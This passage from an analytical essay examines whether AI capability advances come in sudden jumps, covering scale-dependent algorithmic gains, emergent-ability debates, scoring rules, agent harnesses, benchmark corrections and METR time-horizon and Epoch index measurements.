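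Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change instead of measuring it. Their formula gives a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The calculation assumes that developers had been following Kaplan's rule, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they had.

### Adding up the gains to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations so they could compare their results with the earlier estimate. The trend for notable AI models was at that level in 2023, although the largest models of the time used far more.

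| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Natural logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,400 | 8.13 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so their shares must be calculated from their logarithms, which add. The factor of 2.6 is the product of about 1.3 from refinements to the transformer since 2017 and an assumed factor of two from mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word.

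The total from unrounded figures is 3,360, 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better training text and better tokenizers, which split text into pieces for the model, could explain most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues found estimates of up to 3 for the text and 1.68 for the tokenizers, which multiply to about 5, but left both out of the total because they considered them too uncertain. If Whitfill is right, the 22,000 could also be much too high, and there may be no real difference to explain.

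The total is also very uncertain because the extrapolation is so long. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude past the data. Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating". The exponents differ by only 0.026. If Gundlach and colleagues keep the curves at their measured values at 10¹⁶ operations and make this difference a quarter smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. They also found little published work on training LSTMs at larger scales, so a well-tuned large LSTM might do better than the curve predicts.

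The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for more than half of the logarithmic gain throughout that range. It is therefore reasonable to believe that a few changes produced most of the improvement in pre-training methods over this period, but the figure of 3,400 is not reliable.

### Sixty-three per cent a year, or zero

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. For example, a developer might train one model a year with the same design, a transformer with mixture-of-experts, and change only the amount of compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows, so the design's gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. It might be 1,000 one year, 1,630 the next and 2,660 the year after.

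Measured against an ordinary "dense" transformer, in which the whole network works on every word, the same models' gain stays at two every year, so the rate of progress is zero. That is the correct rate for new discoveries, because nobody invented anything during those years. The 63% figure measures how much more an old discovery helped once people had more compute.

The rate of exactly zero depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts is worth a factor of two at every scale, which is probably wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found gains of 7 times at 10²² operations and 20 times at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grew with compute. The rate would then be above zero even against dense transformers. But this strengthens the main argument, because even more of the apparent progress would come from using known methods at a larger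 scale.

Forethought also calculates how much algorithmic efficiency would have risen without the growth in compute, using an earlier version of the results by Gundlach and colleagues. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, but it would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, with almost all of that smaller gain coming from the switch to transformers. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the actual gain depended on the growth in compute.

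This also means that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods produced a total gain of about 20-fold. An attacker who trained a language model from scratch on a small budget would therefore have gained little from a decade of research. This gives defenders only limited protection, because such an attacker can instead download an open-weight model that a large company has trained.

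### Does a rare discovery cause a sudden jump?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress "appears more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest", with long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture. This describes when people discover methods, and capability need not jump at the same times, so the finding may support Zhuo and colleagues less than it appears to.

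*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contains a simple model in which even the largest algorithmic discovery can cause a period of faster growth rather than a sudden jump in capability. Capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose both start at 10, so capability is 100, and then a discovery raises A to 100 overnight. Capability is still 100, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the discovery. Over the next few years, each doubling of compute quadruples capability, where before it would only have doubled it. When T reaches 100, capability is 10,000, and further doublings of compute only double capability again. If compute stops growing, capability stalls however good the algorithms are.

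The model is a deliberately extreme case, and the transformer falls in between. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over an LSTM was already a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. By 2023 the advantage had grown roughly another twentyfold, if we count the Chinchilla rule. On a logarithmic scale, a little more than half of the gain was available as soon as somebody switched, and the rest came as compute budgets grew.

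The part of the gain available at once, a factor of 77, equals about three years of growth in compute at 4.1-fold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated a smaller gain from the transformer, a factor of 7.2 (range 3.3 to 46), which they equated to nearly two years of algorithmic progress. (Gundlach and colleagues credit them with an estimate of 60, but Ho and colleagues quote that figure from an older comparison of translation systems.) Two or three years is well below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

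A late discovery is more dangerous. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, developers would have switched to it with 2023 budgets. By the same extrapolation, they would have gained a factor of several hundred at once, equivalent to more than four years of growth in compute, even if they still sized their models by Kaplan's rule. Something like this happened with AlexNet, which combined an old type of network with fast graphics processors. A long stall is therefore more concerning if compute keeps growing than if it has also stopped growing.

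Very long delays become less likely as budgets grow, because a better method's advantage gets harder to miss. Forethought observes that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods may look useless, or even harmful, in the small experiments where researchers usually test new ideas, so a good method might be rejected for years until someone tries it on a larger model.

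The claim that such discoveries are rare also rests on very few cases. Gundlach and colleagues found two over eleven years in one branch of AI, a change of architecture and a change in how to divide compute. These are enough to show that a few changes can account for most of the total gain, but we can infer little from them about when the next one will come.

### How unevenly other algorithms improve

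Ordinary computer science provides a much larger sample. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to identify 113 families of algorithms, where each family solves one problem, such as sorting a list. It counts a new algorithm as an improvement if the number of steps it needs in the worst case grows more slowly as the problem gets bigger.

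Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average because somebody found a way to avoid exponential growth in the number of steps. Families averaged only 1.44 improvements after the first algorithm, so a typical family improved once or twice and otherwise stayed the same. For example, finding the best binary search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly, seemed to take exponential time until 1971. Two papers that year reduced the number of steps for n items, first to the order of n³ and then to n log n, and no exact algorithm has improved on that since.

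Sherry and Thompson contrast these "large, but infrequent" improvements with computer hardware, which got faster smoothly. But they found that the benefit of an improvement depends on the size of the problem. Replacing an algorithm that takes n steps with one that takes log₂ n steps halves the number of steps when n is 4 and cuts it to a quarter when n is 16. For the family of algorithms that find a point's nearest neighbour, the total gain is a factor of 15 with a hundred items and about four million with a hundred million. A company whose database grows steadily would get much of the benefit gradually, even though the algorithm arrived in a single paper.

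These results support the idea that methods improve in jumps and that many never improve. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the study covers only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct answer. Neural networks give no such guarantee, and a slightly better way of training them can help without changing how the number of computing steps grows with the size of the problem.

### Better text instead of better algorithms

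Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web pages, so their experiments left out changes in training text, a large part of the history. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, filled part of this gap by taking one openly published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

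Better text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the six years, and better recipes gave 3.7. In 2019, the text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, the collections drew on most of the public web, and their makers trained classifiers to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that architecture dominates. Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their experiment begins after the biggest change in the table above. Gundlach and colleagues also found only a small gain from the later refinements.

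When Patel and Han changed the text and the recipe together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is less than the 44-fold gain you get by multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7, because improvements that look large one at a time overlap when combined, as they did in the ablations.

The result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han suspect that a small model needs carefully chosen text because it can absorb so little, while a large one can learn from almost everything. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing failures that never occur in small ones. Their experiment would not detect that benefit.

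Ho thinks that both better data and scale-dependent methods explain the measured gains. He notes that capabilities kept improving in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods. He also finds it hard to believe that architecture alone could have made training anything like a million times more efficient in six years, because DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-2 are so similar in design.

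Data could also cause a genuine stall. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed supply by filtering it. Patel and Han warn that if text written by AI models can't make up for this, the main driver of pre-training progress will stop. They have no particular reason to expect that, and they add that pre-training is no longer the most important source of progress because so many recent gains came from reinforcement learning.

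### Reasoning models

For reasoning models, researchers can compare a language model with a version of it that has had the extra training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Ho and Berg, estimates how much more pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier models to their training compute, then read off the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, this was about nine times GPT-4o's compute. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

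Ho and Berg compared versions of Anthropic's Claude with and without extended thinking and found that the training and the longer answers contributed about equally. For a tenfold gain, that would be a little over threefold each. The figure is hard to compare with the others in this section because part of the gain comes from longer answers, which a user pays for every time the model runs. The curves are also based on few models, and Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model some reasoning models were built from. At the upper end, the equivalent pre-training run may be impossible, since there might not be enough text in the world for it.

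The gain also varied by subject. About a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable pairs showed essentially no improvement, while most improved by more than five percentage points. Reasoning helped a lot in competition mathematics but hardly at all in guessing where a photograph was taken.

A tenfold gain equals about 1.6 years of growth in training compute. It is smaller than the estimated gain from the transformer in 2017, but it arrived faster. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models they studied most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones. Developers could apply the method to large models they already had, as DeepSeek did with R1, instead of waiting for bigger budgets. Methods that improve existing models are therefore the best candidates for a sudden jump, and a defender who watches only chip purchases and new data centres would miss them.

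Progress then sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. Part of the reason may be that this method, too, works better at scale, as DeepSeek's early failures with small models suggested. Forethought thinks it probably does, but finds no conclusive experiments.

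## How much of a jump can be produced by the way it is measured?

A benchmark score can jump while the AI being tested improves steadily, and sometimes while the AI doesn't change at all. The best-known cause is a scoring rule that gives no credit for getting most of a task right.

### Tasks with no partial credit

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p²⁰. At 90% reliability per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. At 95% it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. A nine-point rise in reliability per step therefore raises the success rate by 70 points.

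*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate that a model fails half the time when a task is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps long.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 20-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 steps |

An increase in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look as if progress had stalled on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest task a model can feasibly complete ten times longer.

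Part of the leap from 12% to 82% is real, because the model now makes a tenth as many mistakes. A steady rate of improvement shows the effect of the scoring rule alone. If the error rate per step started at 40% and halved every year, yearly success on the 20-step task would be 0%, 1%, 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. The first two results would look like a stall, even though the error rate had halved between them. Success on a 200-step task would follow much the same curve about three years later, so it would stay near zero for longer but wouldn't then rise faster.

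The scoring rule can also produce only a limited jump from a given improvement. By this formula, halving the error rate can't raise success by more than about 26 points on any task of 20 steps or more. If a score on such a task rises by 50 points between one model and the next, the error rate must have fallen by much more than half, or the formula doesn't apply.

The formula often doesn't apply exactly, because it assumes that reliability stays constant and that models never correct a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named a word at every turn and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns, partly because its earlier mistakes made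 later ones more likely. When the researchers inserted errors into the conversation history, accuracy dropped further.

Reasoning models did not have this weakness. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn without writing out its working, while the reasoning model R1 completed more than 100. Both models faced the same kind of test, so the scoring rule can't explain all of the difference.

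### The dispute over emergent abilities

The argument about scoring rules began when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so that extrapolating from the small models could not have predicted it. They collected dozens of cases in which performance stayed near chance as models grew and then rose well above it.

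At least one stall ended without the new architecture that developers thought it might need. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later beat chance without that change.

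Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such jumps mostly come from the metric. Their reasoning is the same as in the 20-step task. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with its size, its chance of getting a whole answer right stays near zero and then climbs.

Improvement can look sudden when an answer is scored only as wholly right or wrong. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a well-known result on adding three-digit numbers, in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If we treat each answer as three digits that the model gets right independently, accuracy per digit is 22%, 43% and 93%. That improvement is still large, but it no longer looks sudden.

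The result also compares models of different sizes, not models from different years. According to Wei and colleagues' figures, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took about 13 times as much compute to train as the 13-billion-parameter version. Training compute has historically grown 4.1-fold a year, so an increase that large would take nearly two years. Testing more models between those two sizes might have shown a gradual rise from 8% to 80% instead of a jump.

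Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens were wrong in each answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote more test questions and found that the small models scored above chance. A short test can easily miss such low accuracy, since a model that solves 1% of problems has a 61% chance of scoring zero on 50 questions.

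Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. Of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent, more than 92% appeared under one of two metrics, both of which mark an answer as simply right or wrong. This is weaker evidence that the metrics cause the jumps if most of the tasks used those metrics anyway. In a stronger test, they rescored Google's LaMDA models on the same tasks with a continuous metric, the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

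A model can also improve its Brier score just by being less confident, without getting better at identifying the right answer. For each question, the score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gave and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. Lower scores are better. On questions with four options, a model that picks at random with complete confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75.

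Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks at regular points during training. They plotted the scores against loss rather than model size. On eight benchmarks, performance rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which cover exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

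The team rescored the two exam benchmarks with continuous metrics, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve earlier, but only to 0.75, as models learned to stop guessing confidently. This may also explain some of the smooth progress in other studies that use the score.

Du and colleagues found, though, that performance climbed gradually rather than jumping once loss fell below 2.2. A defender could not have predicted the start of this climb from earlier scores but would have had some time to react after it. The value 2.2 is of little use to anyone else, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

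### Why one training run can mislead

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have made the dispute less two-sided. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in size and random seed, the number that determines a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers.

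At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method of addition and those that had not. The share that had learned one mostly rose gradually with size. But someone who trained only one network at each size, as developers of large models usually do, could see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of exact answers, so the scoring method did not cause the split.

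They found a similar split on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They randomised the final layers of a small Qwen model and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up a tenth of the text, one group of copies scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Random guessing earns 25%, and the low scorers had mostly failed to answer in the required format. Much of this jump therefore came from learning the answer format.

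These models are small or partly rebuilt, and nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to check whether the finding carries over. If it does, one company's failure to produce an ability is weak evidence that others will fail. For example, if each training run at a certain scale has a 20% chance of producing the ability and five companies each train one model at that scale, there is a 67% chance that at least one succeeds.

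This may also explain why some results seem to conflict. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Sun and Wang looked at several thousand open-weight models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. Even if each model either had an ability or lacked it, the average across a large population would change smoothly as the share of models with the ability gradually changed. But the frontier depends on the best model, so it can jump while the average barely moves.

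Other experiments have found abrupt changes that remain whichever metric is used. Gu and colleagues, also cited by Berti and colleagues, mixed invented biographies into web text and found that a model memorised almost none of them until it was large enough or they made up enough of the mixture. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them.

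### When the outcome is all or nothing too

Switching to a smoother metric doesn't change how often an attack succeeds. If an intrusion takes 20 steps and the attacker gains nothing without the last one, the danger rises with the rate of completed intrusions, from 12% to 82%, however much reliability per step changed. Berti and colleagues make a similar point about arithmetic. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that whether a jump is a mirage depends partly on what counts as mastering the task.

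Partial credit still gives better warning. In the example of the halving error rate, success on the 20-step task rose only from 0% to 1% while reliability per step rose from 60% to 80%. A defender who recorded only completed intrusions would have seen no reason to worry two years before the success rate reached 36%.

This weakens one kind of argument that a model is safe. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" case, in which a developer uses tests to show that a model is not capable of causing harm. A score of 1% on tasks without partial credit is weak evidence for such a case, because a model can score this low shortly before it starts to succeed.

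At 80% reliability per step, 100 independent attempts at a 20-step intrusion give a 69% chance of at least one success. If the first failure sets off an alarm, the single-attempt figure applies instead. Some attacks also offer partial credit, since an intruder caught at step 15 may already have copied useful files.

### The software around the model

Agents need a harness, the software that passes a task to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the ARC puzzles, shows how much the harness matters. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal by experiment. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

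ARC Prize published two headline scores for GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model keep notes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at several levels of reasoning effort, including these four.

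| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline figures come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, changing the harness changes the score by 36 points. The effort setting greatly affects the score under the Standard harness but barely affects it under the other, so a tester who used the wrong combination of harness and effort could have reported 17.5% for a model capable of 98%.

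The announcement spread as a leap from 7.8%, the score of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a rise of 55 points. The rise looks less exceptional as a change in odds, the ratio of success to failure. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4%, so the odds grew about 21-fold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and about 20-fold from Sol to Astra. On this scale Astra continued a steep trend, though odds are only a rough guide here because the score measures efficiency and 0.4% is a rounded figure.

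OpenAI had found the cause of Sol's low scores in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves when the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old moves instead of deleting them, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without any change to the model. R1-Zero's score also rose after its developers let it write longer answers, but they were also still training it.

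Strands Agents makes a larger claim for its open-source harness. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a weaker model with a listed score of 30.16%, scored 99.95% with the harness. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and a harness tuned to particular games may do worse on others. But if the result holds up, much of the ability that seemed to arrive with Astra already existed in an earlier model.

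The best way to measure how fast models improve is to test them all with the same harness. To judge what an attacker can do, a defender needs results from the best harness available, because an attacker has no reason to use a worse one. Developers can improve a harness in a few days without training a new model.

### Tests that change or contain mistakes

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported 98% for Astra. The first score was on the original 50 problems, and the second was on the 43 in Epoch AI's corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). The update addressed errors in 42% of problems across all of FrontierMath.

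Corrections to the test could have produced a large jump on their own, but they probably explain little of this one. If the original test had marked correct answers wrong on 42% of its problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%, and fixing the test would have added 42 points. But a system that scored 5% on that test would have scored only about 9% on a sound one, so nearly all of the rise to 98% would remain.

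The faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for models to fix, mattered more because scores were already high. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and The Decoder's report on the audit. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so even a programmer who fixed every bug correctly might not have scored above 84%. Frontier models had also seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores. A flat stretch at around 80% on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about whether AI is still getting better at programming.

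Changes of this kind also affect broad indexes. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called Astra a "meaningful step change". But TNW reports that Astra at first scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which is run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That was the same score as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Within days the company had revised the index, and *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026) puts Astra and Fable 5.1 level at 53. Comparing the old scores with the new ones would wrongly suggest that both models had got worse.

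Published baselines can change too. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch page and found five altered figures. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, and Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, went from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. The 11.5% score came from a level of reasoning effort that customers can't buy, and using it instead of 5.5% halves the ratio of Astra's score to Sol's.

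### Months of work in one release

Outsiders can test a model only when its developer lets them, so steady work inside a company reaches the public in steps. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), and the public got it seven months later. OpenAI describes Astra as the result of years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, some of which had presumably gone into earlier models.

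Suppose a company doubles the length of task its best internal model can complete every six months, and releases a model every 18 months. Outsiders see a year and a half without progress, followed by an eightfold gain. If three companies improve at this rate and release in turn, six months apart, the public frontier doubles every six months instead. If all three release in the same month, outsiders again see an eightfold jump every 18 months.

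Such a jump is misleading as a measure of the pace of research, and dating each model by the end of its training would remove most of it. Attackers who depend on public models still benefit from the jump, because their tools do improve eightfold in a day.

### Checks for a reported jump

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives four checks: a different metric, separate subsets of the tasks, different prompts, and a search for the mechanism inside the model. Few readers can search for the mechanism, but most can apply the other three checks to a published result, along with some drawn from the cases above.

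1. If the test gives no partial credit, convert the score into reliability per step. On a 20-step task, 12% and 82% become 90% and 99%. Then look for the same figure for older models, to see whether it was already rising.
2. Compare each score with what guessing would earn. A rise from 0% to 25% on questions with four options may show only that the model has learned to give an answer in the right form.
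3. Find out whether both systems had the same harness, reasoning effort and number of attempts. If the new one had a better harness, look for the old model's score with that harness.
4. Make sure the questions are the same. If someone has corrected the test, use scores for the old model on the corrected version.
5. Break the result down by type of task, and count the tasks. On a 43-problem test, each problem is worth 2.3 points.
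6. See whether the result holds when the instructions are worded differently or include no worked examples. Berti and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which most supposedly emergent abilities vanished without such examples, although the models it tested are now old.
7. Put models in order of when they finished training, if the developers have published those dates, and include rival companies' models. A gap in the record can look like a stall.

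## Can forecasters see a jump coming?

To forecast a jump, people need years of scores on a benchmark that models haven't maxed out, and few benchmarks last that long. Forecasters therefore rely mostly on two measures designed to stay useful longer than any single test. METR measures a model's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index.

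### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, so the horizon measures a task's difficulty rather than how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. An agent makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is

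chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on LessWrong when GPT-5 came out, reported that the model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. These figures imply that b is about 0.8. The curve then predicts 89% success on ten-minute tasks and 26% on eight-hour ones. Results on individual tasks follow the curve less closely. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third.

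*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suggested that the trend might have sped up since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend line starts.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Growth per year, enlarged set |
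|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the first row uses the old estimates for them. Later in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic each put the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year. The 89-day figure therefore looks to be at the fast end of the range.

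Progress looked faster after the tasks changed, even though the models stayed the same. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Part of the speed-up since 2024 may also come from measuring task difficulty by how long people take. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed 26 models and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The horizon rose from about five minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 by the end of 2025. That is six doublings,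 and more than two and a half of them were below 30 minutes, where gains are easier.

Other errors in the human times can change the horizons while barely affecting the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about task lengths. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. It remains untested whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true growth is faster than the published trend.

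In May 2026, along with its result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. If a model's success rate falls as gradually with task length as GPT-5's, a success rate of 60% instead of 50% at a given length means a horizon 64% longer. If ten tasks determine the success rate at that length, one extra success makes this difference.

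Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty at this end. In March, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for them might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. During 2026, forecasters therefore lost the ability to detect a stall or a jump at the frontier from the best-known series in AI forecasting. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

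Horizons also vary widely by type of work. According to a note on limitations from METR (2026), they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because models see poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with the ceiling problem by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D. The expected score is

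score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores.

Suppose a is 1 and an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 88% on it has a capability of 2. If the same model scores 12% on a new benchmark, the new benchmark has a difficulty of 4. A later model that scores 50% on the new benchmark then has a capability of 4, even though it was never tested on the old one. Epoch AI rescales these numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

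Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. It found a similar but smaller acceleration in METR's series, of 40% in October 2024. Comparing METR's figures of 196 days and 89 days would suggest that the growth rate more than doubled. The size of the acceleration depends on which years are the baseline, as does the size of a jump.

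The two series otherwise agree quite well. As a rule of thumb, five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double every seven and a half months, and at 15 points, every four months. They agree partly because the rule comes from the same models, but the agreement still suggests that neither series is badly wrong.
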